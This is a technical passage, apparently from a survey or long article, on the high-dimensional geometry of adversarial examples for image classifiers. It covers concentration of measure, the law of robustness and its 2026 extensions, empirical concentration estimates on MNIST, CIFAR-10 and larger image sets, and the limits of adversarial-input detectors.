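Suppose we want a score of +1 on one region and −1 on another, where each region covers a quarter of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions and the score can take any values elsewhere. Of all regions of a given size, caps grow most slowly when expanded, so the two regions are furthest apart if they are caps around opposite poles. A cap covering a quarter of the sphere begins at a height of about 0.674/√n above the equator, or 0.012, so the caps are only about 0.024 apart. The score must change by 2 over this distance, so L must be at least about 82.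 On the globe, the same two caps are 1.05 apart and an L of 1.9 is enough. In 150,528 dimensions, L must be at least 575.

A network can have a slope of 82, but the guaranteed distance for an input with a score of 1 is then 1/82, or 0.012, which is half the gap between the caps. Making the score steeper increases the margins but does not move the regions further apart.

### Classes with a gap between them

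Lévy's lemma implies that a smooth score is nearly constant on each concentrated piece of the data, but the constant can differ between pieces. The two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, with radii 1 and 1.3, are an example. The distance from the centre has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because moving a point by r changes its distance from the centre by at most r. Subtracting 1.15 from this distance gives a score of −0.15 everywhere on the inner sphere and +0.15 on the outer one. Every input therefore keeps its label under any change shorter than 0.15, in any number of dimensions. No classifier can guarantee more, because the spheres are 0.3 apart.

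Each sphere is concentrated, but their union is not, as with the two islands described earlier. The same construction works for any two classes at least 2r apart. An input's score is its distance to the second class minus its distance to the first, all divided by two. This score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and a margin of at least r on both classes.

A simple method can learn a robust classifier for the spheres from examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* links any two points closer than a threshold slightly above √2. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, so they are all linked. Points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 from each other and 1.64 from the inner points, so they have no links. A small change to a new input does not alter this pattern. Gilmer and colleagues' networks instead learned scores that varied across each sphere.

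### Errors that fill a ball

A limit on slope also prevents a classifier from making a confident error at a single isolated point. If a classifier with slope limit L mislabels an input with margin m, it gives the same label to every point within distance m/L. All of these points are errors as long as the true label does not change over that distance. Testing random inputs may still miss this ball of errors, because a ball can fill a tiny fraction of a high-dimensional space.

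A limit on slope surrounds any confident error with a ball of other errors, but these errors can still be rare because even a large ball has almost no volume in high dimensions. In the cube of 32×32 colour thumbnails, a ball of radius 10 fills less than 10⁻³⁹³ of the space. The share can be larger when the data occupy a smaller region, but it can still be tiny. If the data evenly fill a 20-dimensional ball, a ball of errors with a tenth of its radius contains only 10⁻²⁰ of the data.

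The network with squaring units can be smooth and have a perfect test record, yet still make confident errors. In the extreme case described earlier, the first 250 of its 500 coefficients are 1.2 and the rest are 0.4. If a share s of the squared length of a point on the inner sphere lies along the first 250 axes, the network computes 0.4 + 0.8s and is wrong when this sum exceeds 1. Moving a distance r along the sphere changes s by at most r, so the sum has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.8.

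A typical inner point has s = ½ and a sum of 0.8, which is 0.2 below the threshold. Because the slope is at most 0.8, its label cannot change within a distance of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the nearest error is 0.26 away. The most confident errors have s = 1 and a sum of 1.2, so the same limit guarantees that every point within 0.25 of them is also an error. The ball of errors around each one actually has a radius of 0.52. Yet one such ball covers only about 10⁻¹⁵² of the sphere, and all the errors together cover about 10⁻¹⁷. Testing a billion random points per second would take about three years, on average, to find the first error.

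A single ball of this size would also be far from almost every input. Most inputs are within about 0.26 of an error only because the error region contains a vast number of overlapping balls.

### The law of robustness

So far L has been a free choice. A network trained on real data also has to fit its training examples, and a smooth fit may need a much larger network than a steep one. According to Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 what they called a universal law of robustness. It concerns a network with p adjustable parameters, trained on N independent examples with n-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1. Suppose that its mean squared error on the training examples is below the noise level of the labels by an amount η. Then, up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is with high probability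 at least

η·√(N·n/p).

A fit with a slope of order 1 therefore requires about N·n parameters, whereas a fit with no limit on its slope can need as few as about N. For 50,000 thumbnails, N·n is 154 million.

The proven constants are weak. Peter's version of the formula has a factor of 1/512, so for 50,000 thumbnails and 50,000 parameters it gives a minimum slope of only about 0.1. The law is more informative about how the required slope grows with the amount of data than about any particular network.

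It has three main premises:

- The labels are noisy. Even someone who knew the whole distribution could not predict them exactly, and the noise level σ² is the mean squared error that would remain.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that Lévy's lemma holds for them with the mean in place of the median and possibly a different constant. Uniform data on the sphere satisfy it, as do Gaussian data, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
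- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change to them changes the network's output only slightly.

Peter's version of the proof begins by splitting each label y into its predictable part and its noise z. Let h be the network's output minus the predictable part. The squared error on an example is then (h − z)² = h² − 2zh + z². The average of z² is close to σ², so the average squared error can be below σ² by η only if the average of zh is at least about η/2. The network's output must therefore be correlated with the noise in its training labels.

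A smooth function has difficulty correlating with the noise. By isoperimetry, its values on the inputs differ from their mean by only about L/√n, so it is nearly constant, and a constant has no systematic correlation with noise that averages zero. For any one function chosen in advance, the probability of a sufficient correlation by luck is at most about exp(−N·n·η²/L²), up to a constant in the exponent. But training can choose among many functions. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different ones, up to logarithms in the exponent. For one of them to correlate sufficiently, p must be at least of order N·n·η²/L², and solving for L gives the law.

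Without the noise premise, the law would be false. On the two concentric spheres, the score that measures distance from the centre has only one adjustable number, the threshold, and its slope does not depend on how many examples it fits. The spheres form a mixture of two isoperimetric distributions, so the law fails to apply to them only because their labels have no noise. If someone flipped 1 per cent of the labels at random, the noise level would be about 0.04. A score of −0.98 on the inner sphere and +0.98 on the outer one would reach that level with a slope of about 6.5. A network would need the extra parameters only to push its error below 0.04, which requires memorising which labels were flipped.

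The factor n comes from the assumption of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption for data in a bounded region. According to Peter's summary, the minimum slope then falls to order η·√(N/p), and about N parameters are enough to satisfy this bound. A second bound in the paper does not depend on p and grows like N^(1/n), but for 50,000 thumbnails N^(1/n) is 1.004. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that if images lie near a low-dimensional surface, the relevant n is the dimension of that surface, not the number of colour values.

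### Extensions from 2026

Bubeck and Sellke's proof requires a limit on the size of the weights, and they constructed three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the law. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that the law holds for two-layer networks without such a limit. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for piecewise-linear units, the most common kind. Each unit bends the network's output along a flat cut through the input space. Bends along different cuts cannot cancel, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot change its slope by more than 2L at a bend. Any smooth function that a two-layer network computes with huge weights can therefore also be computed with moderate ones.

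Peter extended the law to data with heavier tails than isoperimetry permits, including all log-concave distributions of suitable scale. (A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for the bell curve and for uniform data on a convex body.) The extended law is in general weaker by a factor of √(log n), but a proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture announced in October 2026 removes this factor. The minimum slope keeps the form √(N·n/p) as long as p times a logarithmic factor is at most 61·N.

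That condition fails in the case where the law is most interesting, a smooth fit to the data. Under the law, a smooth fit to thumbnails should need 3,072 parameters per example, far above the limit of 61. Beyond that limit, Peter proves a weaker bound, under which a slope of order 1 requires only about N·√n parameters. For 50,000 thumbnails, this is 2.8 million instead of 154 million. He also constructs data for which the weaker bound is the best possible, but only in a space whose dimension is exponentially large. It is not known whether the stronger bound holds for log-concave data in more ordinary dimensions.

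von Berg and colleagues removed the score from the law altogether. They measure a classifier's stability by the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label, which is defined even for networks whose units jump between two values. For a finite set of classifiers whose logarithm is p, they prove that any classifier that fits its training labels better than the best possible error rate has a stability of at most order √(p/(N·n)), or of order 1/√n if that is larger. With about as many parameters as examples, the average distance is therefore of order 1/√n.

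If two labels each cover half of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the average distance from a point to the other label is at most 0.014 because of the geometry, however large the network is. Larger networks can become more stable than this only if the data consist of separate pieces. Von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to this case.

They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99 per cent of its training labels, then enlarged perturbations step by step until the predicted label changed. Stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did accuracy on new images. This trend agrees with the law, but the experiment does not test the predicted threshold of N·n parameters, and wider networks could also be more stable for other reasons.

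### A smooth fit that is not robust

The law gives a minimum size for a network that fits noisy training data smoothly. It does not guarantee that a network of that size will be smooth, or that a smooth one will be robust on new inputs.

Fitting training data can require a much smaller slope than robust classification does. Among 50,000 random points on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the closest two are typically about 1.33 apart. If each point is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, a function with a slope of about 1.5 can therefore fit every label. Separating two quarters of the sphere required a slope of 82, but the training points have measure zero, so a smooth function can rise or fall near each of them and stay almost flat elsewhere. Shmalo shows that a two-layer network with 2N units, and hence roughly 2N·n parameters, can fit well-separated data with a bounded slope.

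Each training point then keeps its label within a distance of 1/1.5, or 0.67. But by Lévy's lemma, the score is within 0.1 of its median on 99.9 per cent of the sphere. If the median is zero, the limit on slope guarantees the label of almost every new input only within a distance of 0.07 or less. If the median is far from zero, almost every new input gets the same label.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves a general inequality of this kind. Let R be a network's mean squared error on its training examples, L the limit on its slope, and σ² the variance of the label noise, and let an attacker move each input by up to ρ. The error on attacked training examples is at most (√R + Lρ)², while the error on new examples, attacked or not, is at least σ². In the coin-toss example, where R = 0 and σ² = 1, a slope limit of 1.5 and ρ = 0.1 keep the attacked training error to at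 most 0.0225, but the error on new inputs is at least 1. If a network has memorised noise, a smaller slope makes its robustness on the training examples a more misleading guide to its error on new ones.

A large network also does not have to be smooth, because the law only limits L from below. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, which are two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. These models remain non-robust by that study's measure of sensitivity, however many parameters they have.

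## What has been measured on images

Researchers have used samples of real images to test whether geometry explains the adversarial examples that attacks actually find.

### The error region that grows most slowly

For classifiers with an error rate of 5 per cent, the geometric limit on robustness depends on the error region of measure 0.05 that grows most slowly when expanded by the allowed perturbation. If that region barely grows, concentration of measure does not prevent robustness. Searching for the region directly is infeasible, because the density of images is unknown and there are too many possible regions to check.

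*Empirically Measuring Concentration* replaces the density with a sample of images and considers only simple regions. For ℓ∞ attacks, each region is everything outside a set of boxes, and for ℓ2 attacks, each is a union of balls. The estimate converges to the true value as the number of boxes T grows, provided the sample contains at least T⁴ images. For 40 boxes, that would be 2.56 million images, over forty times as many as CIFAR-10 contains.

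To find an error region that grows slowly, the algorithm first locates dense clusters of images and keeps the region outside them, since a region that touched a dense cluster would soon expand over all of it. It ranks the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, keeps those with the shortest distances, sorts them into T clusters and draws a box around each cluster. Everything outside the boxes counts as an error. The algorithm varies how many images it keeps until the error region has the required measure, then counts the test images within ε of the region.

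In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched among half-spaces instead. Expanding a half-space only shifts its boundary, so its growth is easy to compute exactly. The table compares both methods with networks that Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained to resist attacks. Each entry gives the share of test images in the error region, then the share within the allowed perturbation distance of that region.

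| | MNIST, changes up to 0.3 per pixel | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.2% → 10.7% | 12.7% → 53.0% |
| Boxes, similar error rate | 1.35% → 8.3% | 14.2% → 29.2% |
| Boxes, lower error rate | 1.15% → 7.2% | 5.9% → 18.1% |
| Half-spaces | 1.25% → 1.75% | 5.2% → 6.3% |

The search over half-spaces showed that the MNIST network had seemed close to the best possible robustness only because the other search used boxes. Each region that either search finds gives only an upper limit on the slowest possible growth, so a better search can widen the gap between trained networks and the geometric limit but cannot narrow it.

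Prescott and colleagues also tested both methods on Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where the correct answer is known. If each coordinate can change by up to 1, an error region of measure 5 per cent must grow to at least 25.95 per cent. Their method found a region that grew to 26.4 per cent, while the best region found using boxes grew to 89.8 per cent. They conclude that concentration of measure is not an important reason why existing classifiers are weak on these image sets.

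For ℓ∞ attacks, this conclusion could have been expected without photographs. Among images of random static, a region defined by a threshold on one colour value grows almost as slowly, from 5 to 8 per cent of the images when each colour value can change by up to 8/255.

Photographs are far less concentrated than random static in the ℓ2 distance. In the cube, where images are random static, at least 34 per cent of images lie within 0.49 of any error region that holds 5 per cent of them. On CIFAR-10, *Empirically Measuring Concentration* found a union of five balls that held 5.1 per cent of the test images, and only 5.8 per cent lay within 0.49 of it. On MNIST, a region that held 1.1 per cent of the images had 2.1 per cent within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5. Attacks of that size succeeded on 20 per cent of images against a leading robust network with an error rate of 1 per cent.

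### Errors that a real classifier would make

A half-space chosen only for its slow growth may be an implausible place for errors. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that these estimates ignore the labels. In their example, two classes have Gaussian distributions, and an input's true label depends on which side of the midpoint it falls. The slowest-growing error region is a half-space at the far end of one class, where the labels are easiest to get right.

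A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. The two classes are centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the true boundary is at 0. A classifier that errs on everything above 4.05 is wrong for 1 per cent of inputs, and 3 per cent of inputs lie within 0.5 of an error. A more believable classifier, with its boundary at 0.18, is also wrong for 1 per cent of inputs, but 7.5 per cent lie within 0.5 of an error, because its error region lies between the classes and can expand towards both.

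Zhang and Evans therefore restrict the search to error regions whose images have doubtful labels. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who choose the assigned label) + (largest share who choose any other label).

If 70 per cent of people call an image a cat, 25 per cent call it a dog and its label in the dataset is "cat", the uncertainty is 0.55. It is 0 if everyone chooses the dataset's label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. For CIFAR-10, it can be calculated from an existing collection of human judgements on the test images.

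The error regions of leading networks had much higher label uncertainty than random sets of images. When Zhang and Evans restricted the search to sets with similar uncertainty, the estimated limit on robustness fell well below the earlier estimates. They suggest that images with uncertain labels may explain more of the weakness of robust networks than concentration does.

However, the new limit depends partly on the networks it is meant to explain, because the required level of uncertainty comes from their errors. It applies to classifiers that make the same kinds of mistakes as today's, and one that makes different kinds of mistakes could exceed it.

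### Errors in noisy images

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked around the unknown distribution of images by adding noise with a known distribution. They made many copies of a single image, adding an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The noisy copies have a Gaussian distribution whatever the original image shows, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them exactly.

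Suppose that a classifier mislabels a share μ of these copies, where μ is below one half. Measured in units of σ, an expansion by ε has length ε/σ, so at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ) of the copies lie within ε of an error. This reaches one half when the two terms in the outer brackets cancel. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most

−σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise moves a copy about 5.5 from the original image, which is more than 20 times as far.

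Ford and colleagues compared this limit with distances measured on five networks, three for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran an attack from each copy to estimate the distance to the nearest error. The distances were close to the limit, so these networks' errors are about as far from noisy images as their error rates allow. Gilmer and colleagues had found the same on the two spheres.

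The inequality says nothing about the original, noise-free image. If the error region is a half-space, though, the same formula gives the exact distance from that image to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues found that most test images came close to this prediction. In individual cases it can be well off:

- For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. (The paper gives the share of errors in noise as 0.21 per cent, for which the formula yields 0.115. The printed prediction fits 2.1 per cent.)
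- For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest image labelled "miniature poodle" would be 0.246 away, and the attack found one at 0.189.
- When any wrong label would do, an attack on the same panda reached the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. A half-space that close would contain 38 per cent of the noisy copies.

Adversarial training moved errors further from noise-free CIFAR-10 images than the half-space formula predicted. On MNIST, it made a network more resistant to small changes but no better at classifying noisy digits, so the half-space picture does not fit that network.

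If a network mislabels a noticeable share of noisy images, most noisy images must have an error nearby. To keep half of the noisy copies of an image at least 0.5 away from every error when σ is 0.1, a network would need an error rate in noise below about 1 in 3.5 million. Actual error rates are far higher. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images labelled 99.9 per cent of its training images correctly at σ = 0.15, but only 77.5 per cent of new ones. Geometry therefore explains the distance to the nearest error, given the errors in noise, but it does not explain why networks make those errors.

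### From 64 to 400 pixels a side

MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain only tiny images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started from large images and shrank them to several sizes, which changes the number of dimensions while keeping the subject the same. They used three image sets: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with artificial images from 10 image generators, where the task is to name the generator.

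They first estimated how localised the classes are. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and wrote its volume as exp(−λn). As image size increased from 32 to 96 pixels a side, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30, and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. Even the lowest average, 0.80 at 32 pixels, gives a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷.

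The density theorem gives no guarantee for such a class until πγ exceeds λ, where γ is the mean squared error of the change. At λ = 0.8, this requires a γ of about 0.25, which means changing a typical colour value by half of the full brightness range. At λ = 2.91, the change has to be 96 per cent of the range. In the experiments, successful attacks typically had a γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or changes of 0.25 to 2.5 brightness steps.

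The values of λ are doubtful. VegSeed has 300 original images per class, and Food-30 has 500. So few images span only a few hundred of the 27,648 dimensions at 96 pixels, so a box around them has no volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore produced at least 30,000 variants per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. As a result, the width of the box in most directions depends on these operations and not on how seeds or dishes vary. The researchers call the variants a numerical device and do not present them as a faithful sample of the class. At 96 pixels there are also barely more variants than dimensions, which makes the narrowest sides of the box too short and inflates λ.

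These doubts don't affect the conclusion about the density theorem, because λ would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to change it. For the theorem to guarantee anything about 32×32 images at γ = 10⁻⁴, a class would have to fill at least a ninth of the cube, which means at least one in nine images of random static would have to be a possible photograph of that class of object.

Without a useful theorem, the effect of resolution has to be measured by experiment. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues combined four network designs with four treatments: no defence, adversarial training, and two ways of cleaning up an image before classifying it. They trained each combination separately at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side on each of the three image sets, for a total of 192 networks. Their attack followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed. For each network, they recorded the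 mean squared error that was enough to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, this mean squared error fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB for the most robust network at each size. Attacks therefore needed a much smaller change per colour value on average. But the number of colour values grew 39-fold, so the total length of the change still increased.

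| Image set | Typical change per value, 64 pixels | The same, 400 pixels | Total ℓ2 distance, 64 pixels | The same, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The measured ℓ2 distances grew by factors of 1.3 to 2.6, which falls between two simple cases. If larger images were smaller ones with every pixel copied, as in the enlarged MNIST digits, the best achievable ℓ2 distance would grow 6.25-fold and the change per value would stay the same. If each class filled a fixed share of the cube, the ℓ2 distance would stay below a fixed limit, by the density theorem, and the change per value could fall 6.25-fold. The Food-30 figures are the easiest to interpret, because the same design, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, was the most robust at every size.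 On the other two sets, the most robust design changed with image size.

The experiment measures how robust trained networks are, and the best achievable robustness could follow a different trend. Part of the decline may come from the adversarial training. The training attacks took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that is the ℓ2 length of a step, as is usual for this kind of attack, they could move an image by no more than 2 at any resolution. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 2 is 4.6 brightness levels per value when the image is 64 pixels wide but only 0.7 when it is 400 pixels wide, so training would have used weaker attacks per value on the larger images.

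This cannot be the whole explanation, because an undefended ResNet-50 on Food-30 followed a similar trend. Its total distance rose from 0.41 to 0.91, again far less than 6.25-fold. The trend also does not require a network with more inputs. One of the four designs resizes every image to 224×224 before processing it, so larger images give the attacker more dimensions without enlarging the network's input. That design's total distance on Food-30 without a defence rose only from 0.22 to 0.54.

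The effect was largest on ResynthDB, where the clues that distinguish one generator from another are presumably faint. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the design of neural networks.

### Choosing the wrong label

An attacker may want a particular wrong label, such as "pizza" for a photograph of macarons. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that in the cube this costs only a limited extra distance. Suppose that every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, and that V₀ does not shrink as the dimension n grows. Let U be the density ceiling of the original class. Then for any ε, all but a share

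U·exp(−πε²)

of the class lies within ε + ε₀ of an image with the chosen label, where ε₀ is slightly more than √(ln(1/V₀)/π).

The proof applies the two-step expansion from earlier to the region of the chosen label. The expanded region covers all but at most exp(−πε²) of the volume, so at most U·exp(−πε²) of the original class's images lie outside it.

If every label covers at least a thousandth of the cube, the extra distance ε₀ is about 1.5, and for a millionth it is 2.1. Neither figure depends on n. If γ stays fixed, the distance ε grows like √n, so ε₀ becomes negligible by comparison in high dimensions.

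Both premises are hard to defend for photographs. The theorem requires a low upper bound on density, but estimates of λ from the same work imply an extremely high one. The argument for the other premise is that an accurate classifier must give each label a fair share of the cube. But photographs occupy almost none of the cube, so a classifier could label all of them correctly and still give a single label to nearly all the rest of the cube.

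The theorem predicts that the ratio of targeted to untargeted mean squared error approaches 1, and the measurements agree only in part. On Food-30, the average targeted attack needed 3.6 times the mean squared error of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400 pixels. On VegSeed the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3, but on ResynthDB it started at 3.5, dipped, and ended at 3.9.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also point out that the difference between the two mean squared errors shrank on every image set. This is weak evidence, because all the mean squared errors shrank, and the gap in total distance on Food-30 grew from 1.7 to 3.2. The attack succeeded for every pair of original and target labels, so targeted attacks are feasible at every resolution, but the experiment does not show that the geometry of the cube explains why.

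### The size of a network's class regions

The measurements so far concern either the data or the distance to an error. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examines the regions into which a network divides the cube. It defines the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. The researchers sample this set by starting from random static and changing the image step by step to raise the probability of the class until it passes 0.9.

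They then estimate how many dimensions the samples span. One measure is the participation ratio. If v₁, v₂, … are the variances of the samples along their perpendicular main directions, it is

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …).

When the variance is spread equally over ten directions and is zero in the rest, the ratio is 10. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more similar as the dimension rises. With limited samples, this measure gives only a lower bound on the dimension of the network's regions.

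For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of a class region was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of one class. The second measure gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The paper infers that a network's region for "cat" fills so much of the cube that every image is close to it, and that this causes adversarial examples.

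Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. The paper shows this trend in plots but reports no correlation coefficients. A network with 43 per cent robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. In a network with 71 per cent, the ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. The ratio averaged about 250 in the most robust networks. As the ratio fell, the average squared distance from random static to a class region rose from nearly zero to about 600.

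A high-dimensional set is not necessarily close to most points in the cube. A small ball at the cube's centre has the full participation ratio of 3,072 but is far from almost every point. Shrinking or enlarging a set does not change its ratio. The class regions also cannot each fill nearly all of the cube. An input cannot have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once, so ten such regions have, on average, at most a tenth of the volume each.

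A region with a tenth of the cube's volume would be large enough for the paper's argument, because by the cube inequality half of the cube lies within 0.51 of any such region. The argument therefore depends on an estimate of volume, which the participation ratio does not provide.

A further problem is that the search starts from random static, which varies equally in every direction, so the participation ratio for CIFAR-10 is 3,072 before the search begins. Estimates from a million samples are slightly too low, at about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet. These are almost exactly the values the paper reports for undefended networks, using up to a million samples. The search moved the static only a short way, so the samples kept the spread they had at the start.

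Images that are each a single colour differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue, so a search starting from them would begin with a participation ratio of at most 3. If the search again moved them only a short way, the same class region would seem to have about three dimensions.

This also casts doubt on the trend across the 18 networks. A short search is enough to fool a network that is easy to fool, so the samples still resemble static and the participation ratio stays high. The search has to change the static more to fool a more robust network, and the ratio can fall as a result. Robustness and the participation ratio would then be correlated even if dimension did not help cause adversarial examples.

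The threshold of 0.9 adds to the effect. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent to CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, so the regions above the threshold exclude many ordinary photographs. An attack doesn't have to reach the threshold, because it succeeds once a wrong label is the most probable one.

The comparison with human vision is also uneven. The paper counts every input the network accepts as a cat, but for humans it counts only actual photographs of cats. People still recognise a cat after a faint, independent change to every pixel, so the set of images they would call a cat contains a small ball around each photograph and extends in all 3,072 dimensions.

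The paper connects dimension with distance through a simplified model in which a class region is an ellipsoid with a random centre. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072, which correspond to distances of about 22 and 7. The usual limit on attacks for CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value, allows an ℓ2 distance of at most about 1.7. In the model, even a region that extends in every dimension is typically about four times too far away for an attack to succeed.

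The paper's pictures are more persuasive than its estimates of dimension. Samples from undefended networks look like static to a person, although the networks confidently classify them as cats or trucks. With the most robust networks, some samples from the classes with the lowest ratios are recognisable as deer, dogs or horses. These networks have evidently learned something closer to what people see, whatever the dimension of their class regions.

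*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates the volume of a thin layer around a network's decision boundary. The method draws random points and runs a fast attack from each to check whether the boundary lies within a small distance. The share of points that pass gives an estimate of the layer's volume. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, convolutional networks with less volume near the boundary classified new images more accurately.

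Burfitt and colleagues can apply the method to the whole cube or only near the training images, but the fast attack can fail far from them because the gradient there may be too small to follow. The estimate is then least reliable in the part of the cube that undefended networks are thought to fill with confident mistakes.

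## Whether adversarial inputs can be detected

A classifier that can't label every altered image correctly could still be useful if it rejected the ones it would mislabel. A detector is a classifier with one extra output, written ⊥, for rejection. If the detector in a self-driving car rejects an altered traffic sign, the car can hand control to a person, which is often safer than acting on the wrong label.

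A detector that rejects everything never mislabels anything, so the definition of success has to make it answer ordinary inputs. Tramèr's definition, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), counts a detector f as robust at distance ε on an image x with label y if two conditions hold:

- f(x) = y, so the detector accepts the unaltered image and labels it correctly;
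- for every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) is either y or ⊥.

The robust risk with detection is the probability that a random image fails at least one of these conditions. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, but rejecting an altered one does not, no matter how slight the alteration. The definition compares the output with the original image's label, so it is the corrupted-instance definition, except that rejecting an altered image is also acceptable.

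### Undetected errors and forced refusals

The expansion theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues holds for any unwanted event, so it applies to detectors even though it is not stated for them. Let W be the set of inputs that a detector accepts and mislabels. In a concentrated space, most inputs lie close to W unless W is extremely small.

On a high-dimensional sphere, a detector provides substantial protection only if it makes undetected errors exponentially rare. Suppose inputs are uniform on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of them, and a detector rejects 99 per cent of those errors. The set of undetected errors, W, then has a measure of 1 in 10,000. Without the detector, 99 per cent of inputs lie within 0.084 of an error. With it, 99 per cent lie within 0.109 of an undetected error. To double the original distance, the detector could miss no more than about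 one error in 7 billion. To keep typical inputs 30 degrees away from every undetected error, W would need a measure below about 10⁻¹⁹⁴.

An attacker can also exploit the set of rejected inputs. Designers often set a detector's threshold so that it rejects 5 per cent of unaltered inputs. On the same sphere, 99 per cent of inputs then lie within 0.072 of a rejected one, so an attacker can make the detector refuse almost any input by changing it no more than this. The problem remains even if the detector rejects only errors, because it replaces wrong answers with refusals. The 1 per cent of inputs that were misclassified before still get no correct answer, and 99 per cent of all inputs remain within 0.084 of one of them.

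*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports a detector with this weakness on MNIST. The detector rejected only 1.8 per cent of unaltered digits, and 75.5 per cent of digits were safe by the usual measure, which does not penalise rejecting altered images. But for 99.3 per cent of the digits, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel, about five of the 256 brightness levels, made the detector reject the image.

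But forced refusals are not inevitable on MNIST. Chen and colleagues built another detector, which rejects an image if a search finds a nearby image that gets a different label. They tuned it to reject about 1 per cent of the unaltered digits that it would otherwise label correctly. Their attacks succeeded on only 4 per cent of digits, either by forcing a refusal with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel or by getting a wrong label accepted with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. This result is consistent with the expansion theorem, which gives no useful guarantee for small changes to every pixel of data like these.

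### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr proved a limit on detectors without assuming anything about how the data are spread. The proof resembles an argument about error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits one of two codewords, 000 or 111. A receiver who rejects every other string will notice one or two flipped bits, because turning one codeword into the other takes three flips. A receiver who must choose a codeword can pick the nearer one, which is correct after one flip but wrong after two. In general, a code that can detect 2t errors can correct t errors.

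In the analogy, the original image is the codeword and the attacker's change is the transmission error. Given a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that treats any input x′ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search for a point within ε/2 of x′ that the detector accepts, and output that point's label. If no such point exists, output any label.

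Suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on an image x with label y, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x′. If the detector accepts x′, it gives the label y, because x′ is within ε of x. If it rejects x′, the search within ε/2 of x′ is certain to find an accepted point, because x itself is one. Any accepted point the search finds is at most ε/2 from x′, and therefore at most ε from x, so its label must also be y.

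The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. Its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's robust risk with detection at ε, and its error rate on unaltered images is no higher than the detector's.

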